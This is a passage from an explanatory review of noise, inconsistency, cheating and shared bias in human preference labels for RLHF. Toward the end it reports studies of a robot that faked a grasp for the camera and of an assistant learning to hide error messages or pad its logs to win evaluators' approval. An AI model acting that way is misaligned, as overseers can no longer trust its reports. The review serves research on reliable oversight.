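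Some researchers estimate error rates from the recorded answers alone. Huang and colleagues put workers' average reliability at 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2, counting ties as a third possible answer. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that an automated check flags 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, another public dataset, as suspect.

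### Simulated workers

Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so most research on robot tasks uses simulated workers, usually the perfect judge that Christiano and colleagues used. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a set of simulated workers with human weaknesses. Each one scores a clip by the weighted sum

score = Σ γ^(H−t) r(t),

where r(t) is the programmed reward at step t, H is the number of steps in the clip, and γ is between 0 and 1. The worker then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with rationality coefficient β, and the program reverses the choice with probability ε. Lee and colleagues change one setting at a time:

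| Simulated worker | Setting | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Random | β = 1 | Errs mostly when the two clips are close |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, on easy and hard pairs alike |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of the clip |
| Skipping | Minimum reward | Gives no answer when neither clip is good enough |
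| Tie-giving | Minimum difference | Calls a tie when the clips are nearly equal |

With γ = 0.9, a step ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one. A short-sighted worker might therefore prefer a robot that has just got up to one that walks well and then stumbles.

The random and mistaken workers make independent errors. The short-sighted worker always answers the same pair the same way, so a crowd of identical short-sighted workers would be unanimous even when wrong. Of these workers, only the short-sighted one makes errors that resemble the shared errors agreement statistics miss.

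The team trained agents with two algorithms on four robot tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and tie-giving workers, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. In the hardest task, with a four-legged robot, agents learned more from workers who skipped pairs or gave ties than from the perfect worker. When a worker is forced to choose between two nearly equal clips, even a correct choice can give the reward model very little information.

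Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a real person may not match any single setting. These workers also all answer from the programmed reward, so they cannot improve on it as the Enduro contractors did.

### A human crowd on three robot tasks

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the perfect simulated worker with a human crowd. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. For each task, one agent learned from the crowd's answers, one from the simulated worker's and one from the programmed reward.

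The researchers collected feedback in ten rounds, the last after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps. Each round included 200 pairs of clips for each task, and 50 people judged each pair. They could pick either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell". The researchers used the majority answer, discarded pairs for which it was "cannot tell", and trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs. In all, 2,033 people took part, giving 138 answers each on average.

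The first round allows the cleanest comparison, because every agent had behaved identically until then and all the workers judged the same clips. The crowd's majority matched the simulated worker on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. If each of the 50 people had independently matched it with a probability of 60% on every pair, their majority would have matched it about 90% of the time. Independent mistakes at a constant rate therefore can't explain the low figure for running. Some of the mismatches were ties, which the simulated worker never gave. Agreement among the workers was also low in this round (Fleiss' kappa was about 0.1), so many pairs may have looked equally bad.

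Agents trained on the crowd's answers nevertheless performed better in this round. The table gives each agent's reward as a fraction of the reward earned at the same stage by an agent trained on the programmed reward.

| Stage of training | Source of answers | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
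| Full training, steps 0 to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early advantage to the ties in its answers, which fits the results for the tie-giving worker in *B-Pref*. Over the ten rounds, agents trained on the two sources performed about equally well. After the last round, the agents trained on the crowd's answers fell behind, especially at standing.

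The researchers suggest that people struggle to judge clips once the robot comes close to the target behaviour, but the evidence is mixed. For walking, the crowd's answers matched the simulated worker's less often in the last two rounds. The match rate rose slightly for standing and running, however, and standing had the largest gap in reward. Agreement within the crowd also increased over the rounds, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, which suggests that people found the later pairs easier to tell apart.

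Another possibility is that people increasingly agreed on something other than the programmed reward, but the experiment did not test this. The robot that the crowd taught to "walk" was running, with both feet off the ground at once. If people did agree on something else, the crowd's scores were lower partly because the researchers evaluated every agent by the same programmed reward that the simulated worker used. The agents also produced different clips after the first round, so the later answers are not directly comparable.

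The team then tested whether agreement could identify the most useful answers. Using only the first round, they trained separate agents on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least and a random 100. For standing, the agents reached 0.55 with the high-agreement pairs, 0.44 with the low-agreement pairs and 0.66 with the random pairs. For walking, the figures were 0.56, 0.49 and 0.87. The high-agreement pairs did better than the random ones only in running, at 1.08 against 1.01, a difference within the normal variation between runs. People may agree most on pairs that are easy to judge, and a reward model trained only on those has little evidence about finer differences.

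All three tasks used the same robot, and each answer was the majority vote of 50 people, far more than most projects can afford. The results support using simulated workers for early tests of a method, but they provide little evidence of how well an agent would learn if only one contractor judged each pair.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

The calculations above assume that each comparison has a true label or that each worker has a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many answers reflect neither. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.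 Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a small change in wording can change the answer. Collecting more answers gives a more precise average, but that average doesn't reflect an opinion if the workers had none. If they formed their preferences on the spot, it may instead measure the effect of the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues used scores that people gave on 100-point scales in PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a chatbot's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored identical text at least 15 points apart, and classified 57% of them as showing no real preference and 32% as preferences formed on the spot. But they selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the percentages don't apply to answers in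 general. They also relied on the text's content to classify cases, counting an unstable score for a greeting as no real preference because a greeting gives people so little to have a preference about.

The rate of inconsistency depends on how it is calculated. The median PRISM participant was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs, but only 20% of all similar pairs were inconsistent. The two figures can differ this much if many participants had few similar pairs and a smaller number of consistent participants had many. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 392 of the 673 observations involved two prompts that did differ in harm, so a gap in scores was reasonable. On the pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of observations and by more than 30 in 17%. This is substantial instability, although it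 comes from just three pairs of prompts.

The paper's abstract also overstates the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. It gives the shift in mean harm ratings as over 13 points, but in the analysis, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half as much. The more consistent annotators did rate prompts as more harmful, and filtering changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings may come partly from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

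A person's scores can also drift by 20 points from one day to the next without changing the order in which they put two answers. When the PluriHarms prompts differed in harm, people scored the wrong one higher by more than 15 points in only 7.9% of observations. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that many judgements of clear differences in quality are probably stable.

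The most direct test is to give the same person the same comparison twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retested ten people after three days, and they preferred the same chatbot answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Random choices would have given 50% at most. By the same formula as before, 68% is the rate expected from people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time. Asking such people repeatedly would reveal their preference, though it is weak.

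People can be more consistent when the question is closer to a matter of fact. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Each repeat rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale, though this is an easier standard to meet than choosing the same side twice.

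A crowd's average preference can also be stable even when individual members' judgments are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people which of two chatbot answers containing advertisements they preferred. When the researchers split the data into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each, the reliability was between 0.966 and 0.975. This is strong evidence that the group as a whole has consistent preferences. They may still not be the preferences designers want, because a bias shared by the whole crowd, such as a liking for longer answers, would appear in both halves.

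The argument is therefore strongest for open-ended questions about values, where people may have no prior view, and weakest for tasks such as the robot comparisons, where a programmed reward determines the correct label regardless of what workers think. Designers can find out where their own task falls between these extremes by showing each worker a small share of the comparisons twice, some days apart and with the two options swapped. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small sets of repeated items for this purpose, and note that most public preference datasets contain none.

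## Careless and dishonest answers, and the tests that catch them

Workers record wrong answers for different reasons. Some click at random to finish sooner, some get tired, some lack the knowledge an item requires, some paste the question into a chatbot, and a few reverse their answers on purpose. In every case the reward model receives only a choice between A and B, so designers who want to tell these workers apart have to build checks into the data collection.

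### Random clicking and hidden test questions

The usual check for random clicking is a *hidden test question*, an item with a known answer mixed in with the ordinary work. A coin-flipper gets half of all two-choice questions right by luck, so one or two of them prove little. Suppose that each worker answers 20 and needs 14 right to pass. The chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 14 to 20,

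where p is the worker's accuracy and C(20, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k questions right. A coin-flipper passes about 6% of the time and a worker who is 80% accurate about 91%. Other settings give different trade-offs:

| Worker's accuracy | 20 questions, pass mark 14 | 20 questions, pass mark 16 | 40 questions, pass mark 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 25% | 5% | 13% |
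| 70% | 61% | 24% | 58% |
| 80% | 91% | 63% | 96% |

Raising the pass mark to 16 keeps out nearly all workers who answer at random, but it also rejects more than a third of those who are right 80% of the time. Doubling the number of questions improves both figures but requires 20 more answers per worker that add nothing to the training data. Even on the longer test, a worker who is right 70% of the time has about an even chance of passing.

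Preference comparisons rarely have an agreed answer, so designers have to find some that do. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good hidden question has a near-certain answer and looks like the other questions. They take as candidates the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then filter the list. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model matched the recorded choice for over 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most confident.

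They tested this with 90 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Each person chose the safer of two chatbot answers nine times, and two of the nine were test questions. Half the group got ordinary-looking test questions, while the other half got the same questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. With the ordinary-looking questions, people who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the rest, compared with 81.1% for people who missed one or both. With the added sentence, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

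The disguised questions separated the two groups better, but the evidence is modest. Each person answered only seven ordinary items, and someone guessing at random would pass two test questions a quarter of the time. In one of the marked questions printed in the paper, the added sentence pointed to the more harmful answer, so a careful worker who followed the main instruction would have failed. The seven ordinary items also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment does not show whether people who pass easy questions are better at hard ones.

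Hidden questions stop working once people recognise them. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred of them, citing Checco and colleagues (2018) on how workers can attack a small set.

A company that collects comparisons from its own users cannot easily slip in questions of this kind. *Users as Annotators* proposes showing each user answers from two models, one known to be better. Someone who regularly prefers the better model's answers is probably reading them. The weaker model will sometimes write the better answer, so the check needs many choices from the same user.

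### Lack of skill and entry tests

OpenAI screened candidates before they could label InstructGPT's training data. Ouyang and colleagues had them flag sensitive text and rank several answers to the same prompt, then checked how often their choices matched the researchers'. The candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and said for which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech. The cutoffs were 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but the team applied them flexibly and used its own judgement to make the final choice. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that about 90% of the contractors had an undergraduate or master's degree, and that OpenAI gave no comparable information for GPT-4.

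Candidates fail the screening if they fall short of 75% agreement with OpenAI, whether they misread the answers or read them well and disagreed. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* cites the screening as evidence that the contractors' role was to extend the designers' own judgement. An entry test like this is reasonable when the designers' opinion is the standard, but it would defeat the purpose of a project meant to collect a range of views.

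Asking people whether they are skilled is a poor substitute for testing them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) hired crowd workers to decide whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate, at 80.8%, than the crowd workers who had described themselves as experts in English.

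In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts using the codebooks from published studies. Even with these detailed instructions, they agreed with the original human coders less often than language models did, on both easy and hard tasks.

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting broadly for a short first study and inviting back only the people who did well. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, say that checks during collection become less cost-effective as the volume of data grows, and they put more emphasis on statistical estimates of reliability made afterwards. Judging by the pronoun project, skipping the screening can also be expensive, at least when more than half of the workers turn out to be unusable.

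### Haste, fatigue and the terms of the work

Many poor answers come from people who aren't trying to cheat. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes. Workers paid per item also have a reason to hurry. At 10 cents a comparison, a worker earns $12 an hour by spending 30 seconds on each, and $36 an hour by spending 10 seconds. Time limits also encourage workers to rush, especially if the client withholds pay for overruns, as the contractor in Bianet's report described.

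Research on how pay affects quality is less clear-cut than this arithmetic. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) doubled both the length and the pay of a five-minute survey. They expected tired participants to use chatbots more often, but suspected use was 2% in the long version and 8% in the short one, a difference that could easily be chance. They kept the hourly rate at $15, so the experiment does not show the effect of lower pay.

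Unclear instructions cause errors even among careful workers. The crowd workers in *Observational Equivalence* disagreed more on ambiguous texts. InstructGPT's guidelines changed during the project as the researchers' understanding improved, so an answer that followed the early guidelines could be wrong under the later ones. Hidden questions help here only if someone updates their expected answers whenever the guidelines change. Otherwise they penalise workers who read the new version.

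The simplest way to catch rushed answers is to time them. The cutoff has to suit the task, since 3 to 5 seconds was normal for comparing Christiano's robot clips but is too short to read two chatbot answers. A worker can defeat the timer by waiting before clicking.

### Audits and repeated items

When the correct answer isn't known, a company can have an expert redo some of a worker's comparisons and count how often the two agree. This works badly when tastes differ. Suppose everyone who reads a pair carefully has a 75% chance of preferring the more popular answer. A fully attentive worker then agrees with the expert on 62.5% of pairs, and a worker who guesses on a fifth of them agrees on 60%. A company would need to audit about 4,000 pairs to tell these two workers apart with a 5% risk of error either way.

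Liu, Wang and colleagues found that even in the best case, an auditor who knows how the whole population would split on every pair would have to check between 100 and 500 items per worker in three of the four preference datasets they examined. A company with enough money to do this every week could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

They propose repeated items as a cheaper check, because a person's own earlier answer reflects that person's taste. In their model, the chance that two answers to the same item match is

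P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where η is the share of items the worker reads carefully and δ measures how often a careful worker wavers. If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive worker repeats 95% of answers and one who guesses on a fifth of the items repeats 86%. About 110 repeats are enough to tell them apart.

The saving depends on a small δ. In the three-day retest described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were all paying attention, δ was 0.64, and the same job would take about 1,900 repeats. But the match rate alone can't distinguish carelessness from the lack of a settled opinion, so dropping inconsistent workers may remove people who had no settled opinion along with those who didn't read.

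Repeated items also miss workers who follow a fixed shortcut. Swapping the two options on the repeat exposes a worker who always picks the left one, but not a worker who always picks the longer answer, because that worker chooses the same answer both times.

### Answers written by a chatbot

The first widely cited estimate came in June 2023 from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West's *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise medical abstracts, and collected 46 distinct summaries. They trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and checked its results against keystroke logs. Between 33% and 46% of the summaries appeared to be written by a chatbot. The sample was small, and the task was unusually tempting to hand to ChatGPT because it was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention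 of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found a rate of about 30% for the same kind of task. Measures such as asking workers not to use chatbots and blocking copy and paste cut the rate by about half.

The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. Of the workers, 68% had used it on at least one submission, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

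About half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or another short fixed answer, which is the format of a preference comparison, but Prolific's detector screens only open-ended text. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 for which the histories showed an explicit ban on AI. Assistance was more common on better-paid tasks. This weakens the case that higher pay would prevent it, though those tasks may have been harder.

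The 1% figure could be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than other workers do, or too low, because three-quarters of them also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not have. The figure also covers only one platform, and rates differ widely between platforms. Using the same survey and entry requirements on both platforms in the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They had only about 50 people on each and inferred chatbot use from pasting and from what participants admitted, but errors in the method are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

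Older checks catch some workers who use chatbots. Only 67% of the people Xu and Malkin suspected passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, even though leading chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin think some people used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked through the rest. A timer would have missed the suspected workers, who were if anything slower than the others. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% of responses were low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

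Some submissions may involve no person. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that autonomous agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks, but this does not show how many are in use. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. It found that differences in quality among human respondents mattered several times more than agents did. The study's lead author works for Prolific, which has an interest in that conclusion, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6–41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested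 in person.

The two studies used different tests, and a person who copies from a chatbot might fail one and pass the other. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reply to Westwood* that researchers often confuse people who consult a chatbot with AI agents that work alone. Two members of the team have ties to Prolific, but the distinction matters for preference data because occasional chatbot help with hard items needs a different remedy from a fake account.

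When a worker lets a chatbot choose the answer, the designers get a model's opinion instead of the human one they paid for. This is a problem even though the chatbot's choice may well match the true label more often than a tired worker's. Hidden test questions with clear answers will not reveal the substitution.

### Deliberate reversal

A worker who knows the right answer and gives the opposite is easy to distinguish from one who clicks at random. Someone who is 80% accurate and reverses every answer gets about 4 of 20 hidden questions right, and a coin-flipper scores that low only 0.6% of the time. Repeating questions doesn't catch this worker, because the reversed answers are consistent. The designers can discard the answers or, with enough evidence, invert them.

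Workers with an agenda are harder to deal with. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe research on annotators who misreport their preferences to pull a model towards their own interests. Deliberately corrupting a small share of the labels can change a model's behaviour, so a good average score does not rule out harm.

### Paying for honest effort

Hidden questions can also determine pay. A bonus for passing rewards care when

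bonus × (chance of passing with care − chance without) > cost of the extra effort.

On the test with 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, a coin-flipper has a 6% chance of passing and a careful worker who is 80% accurate has a 91% chance. A $10 bonus for passing therefore gives the careful worker about $8.50 more on average, which makes care worthwhile if the worker values the extra time and effort at less than that. The bonus also works only if the worker doesn't know which items count and the honest answer is the one most likely to earn it. An expert audit breaks the second of these conditions whenever a worker expects the expert to disagree with their honest answer.

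Adding test questions does not always make workers try harder. With 20 questions, a worker who is 75% accurate passes 79% of the time and has something to gain by improving. With 200 questions and a pass mark of 140, the same worker passes about 95% of the time and can relax. Liu, Cai and colleagues show mathematically that this response undoes much of the benefit of better measurement. The randomness in who gets the bonus would fall exponentially with the number of test questions, n, if effort were fixed, but it falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when workers adjust their effort.

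Pay that rises steadily with measured quality gives workers no single threshold to aim for. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this scheme and a single bonus with an ideal in which the company can see each worker's effort directly. Quadrupling the number of checked items cuts the shortfall from that ideal to about a quarter of its size under steadily rising pay, and to a little under half under a single bonus. These results come from a model that assumes workers calculate how much effort to make. The Prolific experiment offered everyone the same bonus, so it cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

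### Paying for agreement with peers

*Peer prediction* pays workters according to how their answers relate to other workers' answers, so it doesn't require questions with known answers. The simplest rule pays for every match, which can reward workers for hiding an error that most others miss. If only three in ten workers would catch the false date in the chatbot answer, a worker who reports it matches a random colleague 30% of the time, while one who keeps quiet matches 70% of the time. Workers can also match every time by all picking the answer on the left.

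A better rule corrects for matches that would occur anyway. It takes the rate at which two workers match on the same pair and subtracts the rate at which one worker's choice on one pair matches the other's choice on a different pair. The table assumes that the better answer and the longer answer each appear on the left in half the pairs.

| What both workers do | Matches on the same pair | Matches on different pairs | Score |
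|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, 80% accurate | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Flip coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always pick the left answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Honest work now scores higher than flipping a coin or always choosing the left-hand option, provided the other worker is honest too. A careful worker paired with a coin-flipper also scores zero, so workers who expect others to be lazy have no reason to start being careful.

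Under existing rules, a worker gets the highest average score by answering honestly. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that this is enough only if every extra point is worth the same to the worker, which isn't true when there is a bonus for passing a threshold. They find that no existing rule naturally makes honesty the best way to pass any threshold without strong assumptions, and they propose one that does for two-choice questions.

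*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. An answer earns more credit the more it helps a separate model predict another participant's answer.

These measures don't stop workers who coordinate on a feature they can all see, such as length. Picking the longer answer, shown in the last row of the table, earns nearly three times the honest score. The correction for chance doesn't reduce this advantage, because the longer answer is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Random pairing keeps two friends from coordinating their answers, but any two workers who know the length rule can still follow it. A few hidden questions on which the longer answer is clearly worse would expose the scheme. Without them, nobody could tell from the score whether workers were colluding or honestly preferred longer answers.

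## Errors that most workers share

Workers who read every item carefully, answer honestly and pass every hidden test question can still make the same error, and collecting more votes then only reinforces it. The error may come from the way people use praise, a view that hides part of what the agent did, or a style of answer that most readers find convincing.

### How people use praise and punishment

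Learning algorithms usually treat a reward as a measurement of what the agent has just done. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal tested this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) by having people train a simulated robot. The trainers gave more positive than negative feedback, rewarded actions they expected the robot to take next, and changed their strategy as the robot learned.

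These habits can teach the wrong behaviour even when every trainer knows the task. Suppose trainers give +1 for each step towards a door and only −0.5 for each step away, because they would rather encourage than punish. An agent that steps forward and back gains 0.5 per round trip. It can repeat this indefinitely, whereas walking through the door ends the episode and the rewards. Rewarding an action before it happens can also teach the wrong behaviour. If a trainer rewards a robot for facing a cup, hoping that it will pick the cup up, the algorithm attributes the reward to facing the cup.

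MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite earlier research in which agents learned reward loops of this kind. They also tested whether feedback depends on how the agent behaved earlier. Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

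The researchers scripted the dog's moves. In the first two episodes, it crossed the green squares ("bad"), took a detour around them ("alright") or took the shortest permitted route ("good"). In the third episode, every worker saw the same detour. The table shows their feedback on its first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | What the detour represents | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
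| Bad | Improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Deterioration | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers who had seen the dog they were training behave badly praised the same step that other workers punished. If an algorithm pools such feedback as ratings of the step, the result depends on how well the agent was behaving when the workers watched it. Comparisons should be less vulnerable to this error, because a worker who sees two clips together can judge them against each other rather than against the agent's past behaviour.

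MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback roughly follows the *advantage function*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after action a in state s, and V(s) is the total to expect there from the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions have Q values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent nearly always takes the best one, the middle action's advantage is about −1. Trainers who first praise a half-right action and later punish it are therefore being consistent, on this view.

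Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f directly as an advantage and shifts the policy by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) offsets the extra feedback that common actions receive. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Leaving the policy unchanged would suit trainers like Cobot's, who gave less feedback as they became satisfied.

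If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. The dog experiment only partly supports this assumption. When a dog repeats its usual detour, the advantage is zero, yet workers gave this behavior the most negative average score in the table. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve, in which case COACH would discourage the detour before the dog had learned anything better.

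In a demonstration, one of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only three and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one constructed case, the trainer gave TAMER many rapid rewards for staying near a ball, and later a single reward for staying there. The single reward lowered the predicted signal for staying, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for staying strengthens that behaviour.

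*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the COACH algorithm to learning from raw images in Minecraft. Its trainer knew the algorithm and chose training strategies to suit it, so the demonstration doesn't show that a crowd could do the same. A remote worker who judges only a few clips may also have little idea of what the agent usually does, so different workers may score it against different baselines.

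### Scores that drift

People's use of a scale can also change while the agent's behaviour stays the same. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023), 90 Mechanical Turk workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip good or bad, and half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order, though nobody told the workers.

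The workers who gave good-or-bad verdicts gave the same verdict the second time in 76.3% of cases. Those who gave scores repeated the exact score in only 25.2% of cases, but 77.7% of their second scores were within two points of the first. Being within two points is a fairly demanding standard, since two random scores on this scale would be that close about 40% of the time, while two random verdicts would agree 50% of the time.

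Average ratings changed noticeably between the two halves for 74 of the 90 workers, rising for 48 and falling for 26. If workers had drifted independently, about as many ratings should have risen as fallen, so some of the drift was probably shared. Yu and colleagues suggest this happened because workers expected the robot to do well at such a simple task. An agent trained while ratings drifted upwards would receive higher rewards for its later behaviour even if it had learned nothing.

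Their correction, STEADY, sorts each worker's scores into a high group and a low group:

1. It labels the first 20 scores by whether they are above or below average.
2. It adds each new score to whichever group keeps the two groups further apart. The distance it uses is, roughly, how far the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other.
3. It moves outlying scores between the groups when the two overlap.
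4. It gives the agent a positive or negative label, weighted by where the score lies within its group.

A score of 6 can be praise from a harsh scorer and criticism from a generous one. Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY earned an average of 4.22 more reward than agents trained on good-or-bad feedback, and 5.12 more than agents trained on raw scores with 5 subtracted.

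STEADY's gain may have little to do with drift. One alternative compared each score with the average of recent scores, which follows a moving scale more directly, yet STEADY beat it by 6.07, the widest margin. STEADY may help mainly because it keeps some information about how strongly people felt. It also separates high scores from low ones without evidence about which behaviour is right, so if most workers overrate the same mistake, STEADY labels that mistake as good.

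### What workers can see

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who judged it on video. The robot instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges were attentive and understood the task, but the flat image gave them little sense of depth. More judges watching from the same angle could have made the same mistake.

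Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. They assume that the worker sees only an observation o, forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of events s produced it, and scores the observation by the average true score under that belief:

perceived score(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where G(s) is the true score of s. The worker then chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula.

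In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The scores below are invented for illustration. A worker who sees no error message believes there is a 90% chance that the assistant left the system alone and a 10% chance that it hid a failure.

| What the assistant does | True score | What the worker sees | Perceived score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system alone | 0 | No error message | −0.6 |
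| Fails and shows the error | −5 | An error message | −5 |
| Fails and hides the error | −6 | No error message | −0.6 |

With β = 1, workers prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 99% of the time, but they would prefer it 27% of the time if they knew what had happened. The assistant would therefore learn to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues call this outcome *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent makes its behaviour look better than it is. Suspicious workers create a different problem. If they believed that 90% of silent logs concealed a failure, silence would score −5.4 and the assistant would no longer gain by hiding errors. But an assistant that had done nothing wrong would also score −5.4, so it would have a reason to spend effort on looking good. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. In one of their examples, the assistant clutters its output with overly long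 logs. They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, an agent that maximises perceived scores at the expense of true ones must show at least one of these two faults.

If designers know what workers believe, they can sometimes undo the error. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) argue that when a worker praises the robot hand for merely being in front of the ball, the reward model should credit grasping, because the worker thought the hand had grasped the ball. This works only if the feedback covers enough different beliefs. If workers believe the ball was grasped whenever the hand is near it, designers can't tell from their answers whether they value the grasp or the nearness. Designers also rarely know what each worker believed. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might help approximate those beliefs,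 but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

The same analysis applies when workers can see everything but can't understand it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, where a worker may see every line and still not know whether the proof is correct.

### What workers find convincing

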